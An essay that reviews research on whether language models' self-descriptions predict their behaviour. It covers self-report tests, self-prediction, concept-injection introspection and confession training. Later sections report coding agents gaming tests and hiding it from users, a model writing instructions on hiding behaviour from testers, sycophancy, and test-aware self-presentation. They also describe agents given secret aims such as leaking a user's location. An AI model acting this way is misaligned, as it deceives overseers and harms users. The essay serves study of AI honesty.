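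Ruth might work late knowing that it makes her colleagues look lazy, but not caring whether it does. Colin could then say that she showed them up on purpose. If her late evenings had instead won the whole team a bonus that she cared about just as little, he probably wouldn't say that she won it on purpose. To learn what Ruth wanted, a listener would have to ask Colin whether she was trying to show her colleagues up or only knew that she would.

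### From benefit to motive

Colin's main evidence that Ruth is ambitious is that staying late helps her career. But if the head of department notices everyone who stays late, kind helpers gain as much as ambitious ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the benefit does not change the odds that she is acting from ambition rather than kindness. It is still useful because it suggests an explanation to investigate.

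Promotion was Ruth's aim only if she expected her evenings to help her get it and acted for that reason. It cannot have been her aim if she had no idea that the head of department noticed, even if her evenings did help. If she wrongly believed that he noticed, she may have been aiming for promotion even though she gained nothing.

Biologists make a related distinction between why a behaviour persists and what drives an individual to do it. In 1971, Robert Trivers showed how helping unrelated individuals could evolve if they returned the favour often enough. He suggested that natural selection had favoured emotions such as sympathy and gratitude because they drew people into such exchanges. Sympathy would then exist because it benefited our ancestors, but someone who feels it may just want to relieve another person's distress. "Helping evolved because it benefits the helper" and "Ruth helped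 because she felt sorry for him" answer different questions, and both can be true.

Benefits can sustain behaviour over shorter periods too. A firm may keep a custom of helping newcomers because it reduces resignations, even though none of the helpers is thinking about resignations. Ruth may have formed the habit of helping because people thanked her, even though she never helped in order to be thanked.

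In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that people often have selfish motives that they hide even from themselves, because motives they don't know about are easier to hide from others. As well as showing that kind acts benefit the people who do them, they look for behaviour that fits its stated purpose badly and a hidden purpose well. For example, donors seldom research which charities do the most good, and tend to give more when others can see them. Both habits are easier to explain if donors want to look generous as well as to help. Simler and Hanson accept that people also have noble motives.

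That argument makes it less likely that people give purely out of charity, but it doesn't establish a hidden motive unless other explanations can be ruled out. Donors may skip the research because it is tedious, or because they don't know how much charities differ. An audience may remind people of a duty they sincerely accept. Sympathy may also have evolved to be stronger when others are present, in which case reputation would explain why the emotion works that way, even if the donor isn't seeking it.

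We can make more specific predictions about someone with a hidden desire for reputation. They should give less when nobody will find out, and switch to an easier way of impressing people when one is available. Experiments that separate rival motives test these kinds of predictions. Even a clear average result for donors wouldn't show whether Ruth is typical. Her denial wouldn't settle much, but Colin can't count it as evidence that he is right.

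### Taking an account apart

Suppose Colin says, "Ruth stayed late again on Tuesday to make the rest of us look lazy." A listener can ask him what he observed, what effect it had and what motive he inferred.

| Part of the account | Colin's answer | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Ruth was at her desk with a newcomer when he left at seven. The newcomer told him that they finished at eight. | Ask the newcomer, or look at the door records. |
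| Effect | The head of department praised her on Wednesday, and Colin felt that he looked lazy. | Ask other people who were there. |
| Inferred motive | She wanted her colleagues to look lazy. | Find out whether her job required her to stay, and whether she stays when the head of department won't hear about it. |

Colin's original sentence joined all of this with the word "to", which presented an effect as an aim. The word "again" is a claim about other evenings, and he should say which ones he remembers. If the head of department did ask Ruth to train the newcomer that week, Colin's observation and his account of Wednesday can both still be accurate, but he loses most of his reason for thinking she wanted to show anyone up.

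## Do language models' descriptions of themselves predict what they do?

In most recent tests, language models' descriptions of themselves have been a poor guide to what they do, though their answers to some narrow questions have been more accurate. Reliable self-descriptions would save developers and regulators a lot of work, because a model can answer within seconds the same kinds of question that psychologists ask people, while observing its conduct across thousands of tasks takes far longer.

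### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, followed a typical procedure, asking each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Contreras told the model that there were no right or wrong answers, then asked it to rate how well a statement, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", described its typical behaviour, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About half the statements were worded so that agreement indicated less of the trait being measured, and Contreras subtracted the answers to these from 6. A model that agreed with everything would therefore score in the middle on a balanced set of statements.

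Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. Contreras asked each question 30 times and took the average. These averages were very stable: scores from the first fifteen runs correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last fifteen. Another common check on reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the questions on one scale rise and fall together. For a scale of k questions,

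α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score).

An alpha near 1 means that the questions agree closely, and Contreras's five scales scored between .93 and .97.

Stable answers show less about a model than they would about a person. Someone who describes herself the same way a year later has kept that view through a year of experience. A model starts every conversation in the same state unless its developer changes it, so thirty runs are thirty samples from the same distribution. Their average will stabilize with enough runs, whether or not it is related to how the model behaves.

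The stability can also disappear when the question format changes. Contreras wrote 60 multiple-choice scenarios to measure the same tendencies as the agree-or-disagree statements. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07, so at least one of them is a poor measure of those tendencies.

To test whether models' self-descriptions are valid, researchers have to compare them with behaviour, and they have done so in three ways. Some studies check whether a model's behaviour changes when its self-description does. Others check whether the models that call themselves most cautious behave most cautiously. A few test whether a model can predict the situations in which it will behave badly.

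### Personality tests made for people

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models a standard questionnaire on the five broad personality traits and another on self-regulation. The answers formed a coherent profile. For example, models' scores for self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism (proneness to worry), much as they do in people.

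The researchers then gave twelve models tasks psychologists designed for people. In a card game, each model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after it was told that good cards added to its winnings and bad cards reduced them. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, they had each model answer a moral dilemma and then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing view. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations with social groups and how well each model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

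Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists have found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

This was a demanding test because each model's self-descriptions differed only through chance, the randomness setting and small changes to the general instructions. It is a little like asking whether Ruth helps more on mornings when she happens to rate her kindness at 4 instead of 3. But Han and colleagues also produced much larger differences by telling models to adopt a persona. An agreeable persona greatly raised self-rated agreeableness but had only weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy. A self-disciplined persona also changed the questionnaire answers, but not the risks that models took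 in the card game.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They took 155 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as claims about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a claim about recommending this to other people. They then turned each statement into situational judgement tests, which are short dilemmas with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

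Three people checked whether each dilemma tested its statement, and 2,262 dilemmas passed. Ten other people chose the action they preferred in each. The researchers sampled 20 replies to each dilemma from each of 25 models, and another model sorted the replies by the action they recommended. For the comparison with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model that usually favours caution might sensibly abandon it when the right answer is obvious.

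All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence that the models misdescribed themselves, because a rating out of 7 and a percentage of choices have no common unit. The human participants chose the impulsive action about 42% of the time across all the dilemmas, so a model that did so 55% of the time would not be extremely impulsive. The stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict how they ranked against each other. However, the study measured the advice that models gave to other people, and a model that recommends a rash purchase might still be careful when it handles a user's money itself.

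### Questions written for language models

Questionnaires designed for humans may cover the wrong things. A model's answers about its extraversion might be uninformative even if it can accurately describe how often it refuses requests or adds disclaimers. To test this, Contreras gave 25 models from 17 developers 300 questions about such habits. Contreras then used a statistical method to group questions with related answers, which produced five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

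Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests that gave models a chance to show these tendencies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The human and model ratings of how the 25 models behaved agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of .51. The 25 models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18.

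Imperfect human ratings do not explain the result. They were reliable enough that accurate self-reports could have correlated with them at between .55 and .78, depending on the scale. The self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness, which people rated most consistently. Self-reported guardedness correlated with their ratings at −.14. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

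Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, or .71 after correction for the unreliability of both measures. With only 25 models, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be anything from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). It better predicted how often the model offered further, unrequested help (.35), so the models may have described this habit more accurately than the length of their responses.

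These results resemble Vazire's findings on people, who judge themselves least accurately on traits that reflect well or badly on them. Wordiness is a fairly neutral habit, but Contreras suggests that training puts more emphasis on caution, which could distort how cautious models say they are.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with model judges' ratings (.53) than with people's ratings (.18). A developer who checked self-reports only against other models' ratings might wrongly conclude that the self-reports were valid. The difference was only just significant in a single test, so the test needs repeating.

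In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models could predict the situations in which they would behave badly. For instance, they measured how often a model abandoned correct exam answers in each subject when a user objected, and asked the model to predict these rates. Across nine sets of tests, including tests of lying under pressure and breaking rules, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was .04. It rose to .24 when the models saw the exact test questions.

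Some of that improvement could come from knowing how AI systems generally behave, so the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" while showing them the same test questions. These answers predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at .28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at .35. Colin would suspect Ruth of repeating a common view of office workers if her colleagues' descriptions of themselves predicted her conduct better than her own did. The larger models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better than smaller models at predicting how AI systems behave, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves.

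### Specific intentions and the effect of asking

In people too, broad traits predict single acts only weakly, and specific intentions predict them much better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether the same is true of eleven language models. The models rated statements such as "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully" rather than "I see myself as someone who is cautious." The tasks covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias (stereotyped associations). For each task, the researchers asked about two contrasting policies, such as judging independently and deferring when uncertain, and then measured how closely the model's behaviour followed the policy in the questions.

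When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, specific statements predicted behaviour at an average of .40 excluding implicit bias, and .25 including it. The .40 figure is close to the average of .47 for human intentions. The five broad traits predicted almost nothing, although they were measured in the same conversations. Results for individual models ranged from .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

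A link between a model's self-description and its behaviour could have two explanations. In the common-cause explanation, a lasting feature of the model shapes both, so the self-description is evidence of a disposition. In the priming explanation, the questions and answers themselves change the behaviour. A language model's output depends on all the text before it, so a model that has just endorsed independent judgement may behave more independently for the rest of that conversation. Sherman's charity experiment showed a similar effect in people, who were more likely to volunteer after predicting that they would.

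To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues also put the questions and the task in different conversations, so that the model had no record of its answers when it did the task. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two arrangements.

| Task | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
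|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared, which strongly suggests priming. Several models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time when those questions weren't in the conversation. An auditor who asked about sycophancy and then tested for it in the same conversation could have approved a model that usually gives in.

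Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, since most of the link between reports and behaviour remained. Kocielnik and colleagues call this conclusion provisional because their two honesty policies were not true opposites. The separate conversations also shared general instructions and a randomness setting, which could have affected both the reports and the behaviour. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

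The researchers also see a common cause behind the result for implicit bias, where the models' statements and behaviour were reliably opposed. They compare it to people whose effort to suppress a bias backfires. But the same opposition could arise without any suppression if a model always endorses unbiased judgement, always rejects quick intuitive judgement, and shows the same stereotyped associations whatever the questions. The near-perfect stability of the behaviour (.98) fits this simpler explanation.

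Models' descriptions of themselves can be inaccurate even when the questions are specific. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' conduct in everyday tasks with their answers to 23 questions about that conduct, such as what they do when a user's requirements conflict. The answers only partly matched the conduct and did not reliably identify what each model did most often.

Researchers can test for the common cause more directly by changing a model's internal workings. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can "steer" it by adding a fixed pattern to those numbers as it runs. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four small open models while they answered questionnaires and, separately, played two games of risk. If one internal disposition controlled both, a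 pattern that changed the answers should also have changed how the models played.

Patterns derived from descriptions of risk-taking people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the play in none of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices changed the play in all 16 tests and had little effect on the answers. Patterns derived from direct instructions to take risks seemed to change both, but only 32% of their effect on play remained after the researchers removed cues such as wording about large quantities.

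This is good evidence against a common cause behind these models' self-reports about risk and their risk-taking, though the link between the two had been weak from the start. The experiment did not test honesty, so it is not evidence against a common cause there. The models may also have had no general attitude to risk to report, because patterns that changed play in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

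### How training shapes a self-description

A language model first learns to continue text, and its answers to a questionnaire might then resemble almost anyone's. Developers next train it to act as an assistant, using example answers and judgements about which answers are better. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after this second stage. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits. But this kind of training did not make the self-descriptions good predictors of what the models do.

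Some developers train self-descriptions on purpose. In 2024, Anthropic described how it trained character traits into its Claude models. It listed the traits it wanted and had Claude write questions relevant to each, including questions about Claude itself. Claude then wrote several answers and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait, and Anthropic used the rankings for further training. Anthropic wanted Claude to have these traits as well as claim them, and the training may have worked. But a model trained this way would probably claim the traits even if the rest of its conduct had not changed, so the claim is weak evidence that it has them.

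Training can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Users tend to like an assistant that sounds helpful and even-tempered, and developers want one that sounds safe to customers and regulators. If the people who judge answers share these preferences, training will reward self-descriptions that match them. Contreras thinks this may explain the broad responsiveness scale, on which models present themselves as good assistants.

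Models' answers also shift when the questions look like a test. Contreras cites a 2024 study in which Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave models a personality questionnaire. With more questions in a conversation, the answers moved towards the more desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, probably because a longer list is easier to recognise as a personality test. The effect was larger in more capable models. Contreras asked each question in a separate conversation, which should have reduced this effect, and still found that self-reports did not match behaviour.

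Blandfort and Pawar found that when high rates of a behaviour were harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were, on average, 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Naming the model in the question did not make its predictions more accurate.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada and Furukawa (2026) made nine models choose between pairs of equally flattering statements. This greatly reduced the models' bias toward socially desirable answers compared with ordinary rating scales. However, they had assigned each model a persona and checked whether its answers matched. The experiment shows that this format can recover an assigned description, but it does not show that the description predicts what the model does.

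Some of the errors models make about themselves are unflattering. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in concrete scenarios and found an average gap of about 23 percentage points. The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, where models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were. Taubenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite for impulsive advice. What counts as flattering may also depend on the developer. Users complain about assistants that refuse harmless requests, so Claude Opus 4.6's claim to be unguarded may be as much a selling point as a claim to be careful.

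### Is this like human self-presentation?

People answer in similar ways. Job applicants give more favourable answers when something depends on their answers, and people are often franker about what "most people" do than about what they do themselves.

But the studies of models give little sign of the hidden, less flattering self-knowledge that people who manage impressions usually have. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, a method for getting people to admit to embarrassing behaviour by asking only how many statements on a list are true of them, not which ones. With models, this revealed nothing that direct questions had not. Asking about AI agents in general did remove most of the understatement, but those answers described AI systems in general and not the particular model.

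Self-deception is a closer comparison, but it also fits badly. Ruth's view of herself is a distorted version of what she has seen herself do for years. A language model ordinarily has no such memories, so its self-description can come from training alone. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in other situations, the average correlation rose from .04 to .19. A separate model that read the same records predicted the behaviour better, at .28.

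An employer can get more accurate answers from people by asking when nothing depends on the result. But pressure during training shaped a model's answers, and promising the model that there are no wrong answers cannot undo that.

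## Can a language model detect and disclose its own tendencies?

A language model may misdescribe one of its tendencies because it lacks access to it, or because it has access but is unwilling to report it. A model has access if information inside it about the tendency can affect what it writes about itself. It is willing if its answers include that information when someone asks. In the same way, Ruth may not know that she is short with slow learners, or she may know and leave it off her appraisal form.

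The mismatches between questionnaires and conduct could arise because a model can't detect its tendencies or because it has learned to deny them. Training it to be candid could help only with the second problem, and giving it better access to its tendencies could help only with the first.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives an example of agents recognising a problem in their work without disclosing it. It examines 467 episodes in which agents built on five language models cheated at programming tasks by writing code to satisfy a test that conflicted with the specification. Two judges assessed what each agent wrote while working and what it then told the user. In 454 episodes (97%), the agent recognised the conflict in its working text, and in 163 it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But only 259 of the final reports (55%) disclosed the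 conflict at least partly. In at least 195 episodes, therefore, the agent had recognised the conflict but the judges did not both find that it had told the user.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a more active kind of concealment. OpenAI disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol many times added instructions for its future versions on how to hide mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. To write such instructions, a model would almost certainly need some information about what there was to hide.

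### Reporting a trained tendency

To test whether a model has access to its own tendencies, researchers need a tendency that they know it has and that it cannot have read about. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples) to seek or avoid risk. The examples showed the behaviour without describing it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the models could then report the new tendency with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation hinted at it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) reports that other models in the same research, which had learned to write insecure code, could say that their code was insecure.

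A self-report that uses a broad label such as "risk-seeking" can be wrong in only a few ways, so Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test. They invented 100 decision-makers who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five features, and the researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and +100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. His choices followed the same kind of weighted sum that Morris and colleagues used to study people choosing homes.

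The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using, which correlated with the intended ones at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each feature. The models did not state a choice in these conversations, so they could not infer the weights from an earlier answer.

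| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the trained choices | .10 | −.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| Same model, after practice at accurate reporting | .74 | .75 |
| New choices with no trained weights, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| New choices with no trained weights, after practice | .71 | .70 |

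The original models' scores show that common sense was little help in guessing the weights. During practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half, so the models could not have memorised the test answers.

The results for new choices are weaker evidence of access. A model asked which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer relies on its general picture of him, and it could use the same picture to guess his priorities. Practice may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models introspect at all, because fine-tuning on choices might have taught them the accurate reports as a side effect.

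Even so, these reports were far more accurate than the self-descriptions that Contreras collected. One likely reason is that Macbeth's preferences about ceilings reflect neither well nor badly on the model, so training was unlikely to distort its answers. The questions were also much more specific.

Research on fine-tuning also suggests that a model's self-report may be accurate without anything like self-examination. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a study by Bozoukov and colleagues, who made a very small change to a single layer of a model, one of the successive stages through which it processes text. The change was enough for the model to report its new behaviour, and adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity had the same effect. The pattern that makes a model choose risky options might also make it more likely to write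 about risk, in which case its report would be right. The models' existing attitudes to risk seem to work differently. In the steering experiments by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, the patterns that changed how models played hardly changed what they said.

The same paper also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that such self-reports get worse when the trained behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This is a serious limit, because a model that is reckless only in certain conversations is less likely to say so than one that is always reckless, and an auditor would need its report more.

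### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Researchers now give language models a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test, in which a self-report has to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. They train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same data. If the first model predicts better, it must be using information beyond that data. Researchers call this privileged access.

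*Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models given the same training data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting the feature it was asked about. A prediction made this way would not reveal why the model gives that answer.

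A simulation of that kind could still be useful, because a model that can run through a described situation can predict what it would do there. Ruth does something similar when she imagines a newcomer interrupting her at five to six. But a short description may leave out whatever would have triggered the behaviour, and an agent's conduct over a hundred steps is harder to simulate than a single reply.

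Other tests have found no advantage. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its randomness setting was high or low, while other models judge the same sentence. The other models are needed for comparison because a rambling sentence suggests a high setting to any reader.

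*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each became much better at predicting itself. But each also learned to predict the other model as well as that model predicted itself, which suggests that the improvement came from the training data.

When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the predictions improved greatly, but the training also changed the behaviour. In a test of discrimination, it made one model behave more like a typical language model, so a forecast based on the average model also became more accurate. A researcher who didn't retest the behaviour after training could mistake some of the improvement in the model's self-predictions for better self-knowledge.

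*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that models have an advantage in explaining their own behavior. It tested whether a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict what it would do next. The model's own explanations helped more than those from outside models, even more capable ones. Access to its own written reasoning may explain part of this, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before answering.

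*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed, which seems right. These studies tested different models on different tasks, and an advantage in explaining an answer doesn't conflict with the lack of one in judging grammar. An auditor gains little by asking a model about itself when an outside model predicts its behavior just as well.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Another approach is to change a model's internal state directly and ask whether it notices. Lindsey did this with Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Anthropic first announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that a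 researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because a model that had just written about bread for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

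To check whether injection simply made the models say yes more often, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The number of yes answers did not rise. The result depended on telling the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model said that the ocean remained calm while denying that it had detected anything.

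A further experiment resembles the choice-blindness studies. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Opus 4.1's reply, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he injected the matching concept into its internal activity before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended, claiming an intention that he had planted. So its answer depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text, unlike the answers of most of Johansson's participants, which did not depend on their earlier choices.

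Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Counting only intelligible replies, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32%, depending on which layer received the injection. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection. Both named the right concept much less often, no more than 14% of the time.

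When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to what the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Their control questions are another reason for caution. At one setting, the injected model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and at many layers it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At some layers, though, it said yes clearly more often when asked about its own injection than when asked any of the control questions.

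Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even detection shows awareness of an internal state. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Both results are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

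The objection is also conceptual, because a system could accurately report a change in its states without representing those states in any interesting sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a limit, and it would often be right. Lindsey accepts that he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states. For an auditor, this matters less than whether the reports are accurate, since accurate reports are useful either way. But the reports are of limited use if the model cannot distinguish a strange prompt from a change inside itself.

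*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers the objection that models respond only to odd text. Three models had to identify which of ten positions in a text had received an injected concept, and all three beat the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name in the text instead of injecting the concept, so the words alone do not explain the result.

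All of this concerns a momentary state that an experimenter created. Noticing "bread" is very different from noticing a tendency to flatter users, which may never stand out as unusual because the model always works that way.

### Failing to notice or failing to say

Some of the failures in these experiments look like unwillingness. Lederman and Mahowald found that, in trials where the models denied an injection, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" partway through processing than on ordinary trials, but later layers suppressed it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving a Qwen model accurate information about how such introspection might work raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.2%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

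Developers train assistants to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether this training also makes models deny injections by removing the pattern of activity associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the change had only made the model more agreeable, false alarms should have risen about as much as detections.

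Before the change, a denial was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. The model said no on 89.2% of trials with an injection and on all trials without one, a likelihood ratio of .89. If the probability of an injection was initially 50%, a "no" lowered it only to 47%. After the change, a "no" lowered it to 28%, because the model said no less often on trials with an injection.

However, training can also help. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, became able to tell the difference when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Assistant training apparently gave these models both the ability to detect injections and a tendency to deny detecting them.

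### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Li and colleagues worked on willingness directly, with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answered correctly and one in which it answered incorrectly. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, so it learned both to make some mistakes and to admit them.

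They then gave the model four tasks of a quite different kind. In one, it booked flights for a conference, with secret instructions to use only American Airlines even though other flights were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it acted as a tutor and tried to obtain the user's email address or send them a suspicious link. The researchers instructed the model to keep these aims confidential. For comparison, they also ran each task without a secret aim.

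Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and scored its answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted one, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model averaged .98, and falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. In three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made no difference.

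A false-confession rate of 1% is low, but half of the test runs had a hidden objective. Suppose instead that only one agent in 1,000 has one, and that under questioning 97% of these agents confess and 1% of the rest confess falsely. Then only about 9% of the agents that confess would have a hidden objective, though a confession would still be a good reason to investigate.

Another limit is that the secret aim was written in the model's instructions, so the model clearly had access to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model which acquired an aim through training might be unable to put it into words, however candid it was. The confessions described what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. After fine-tuning, the model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before.

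Some of the confessions may have come from disobedience as well as honesty, because confessing meant ignoring an instruction to keep quiet. In a separate test where the developer's instructions conflicted with the user's, the fine-tuned model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this disobedience contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

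The results depended on the model having made the mistakes itself. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers as ready-made text and trained the model only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two tasks, and questioning the model revealed no details on any task.

### What an honest confession leaves out

OpenAI has also experimented with having models write a confession separate from the answer. If one score covers both the work and the report on it, a model that admits to a shortcut may lose the reward that the shortcut would have earned, and training will gradually discourage admissions. A developer can avoid this by grading the report only for honesty and not letting it affect the score for the work. Ordinary training may also make a model less candid about its failures than it was. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* found the disclosure of failure "unstable under reinforcement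 learning", the kind of training that rewards results.

A separate confession still leaves out whatever the model does not represent as wrong. Li and colleagues showed how much this matters using questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer. Some versions of the model learned to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contradicted what the model otherwise treated as true. These versions later mostly failed to confess hidden objectives, while versions that learned to endorse the usual wrong answer confessed much more often. The training seems to have taught the model to match its statements to its own view of the facts, so its honest reports would include any mistakes in that view.

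If neither the model nor the person grading its confession notices a fault in the model's work, the confession will omit the fault and still receive full marks for honesty.

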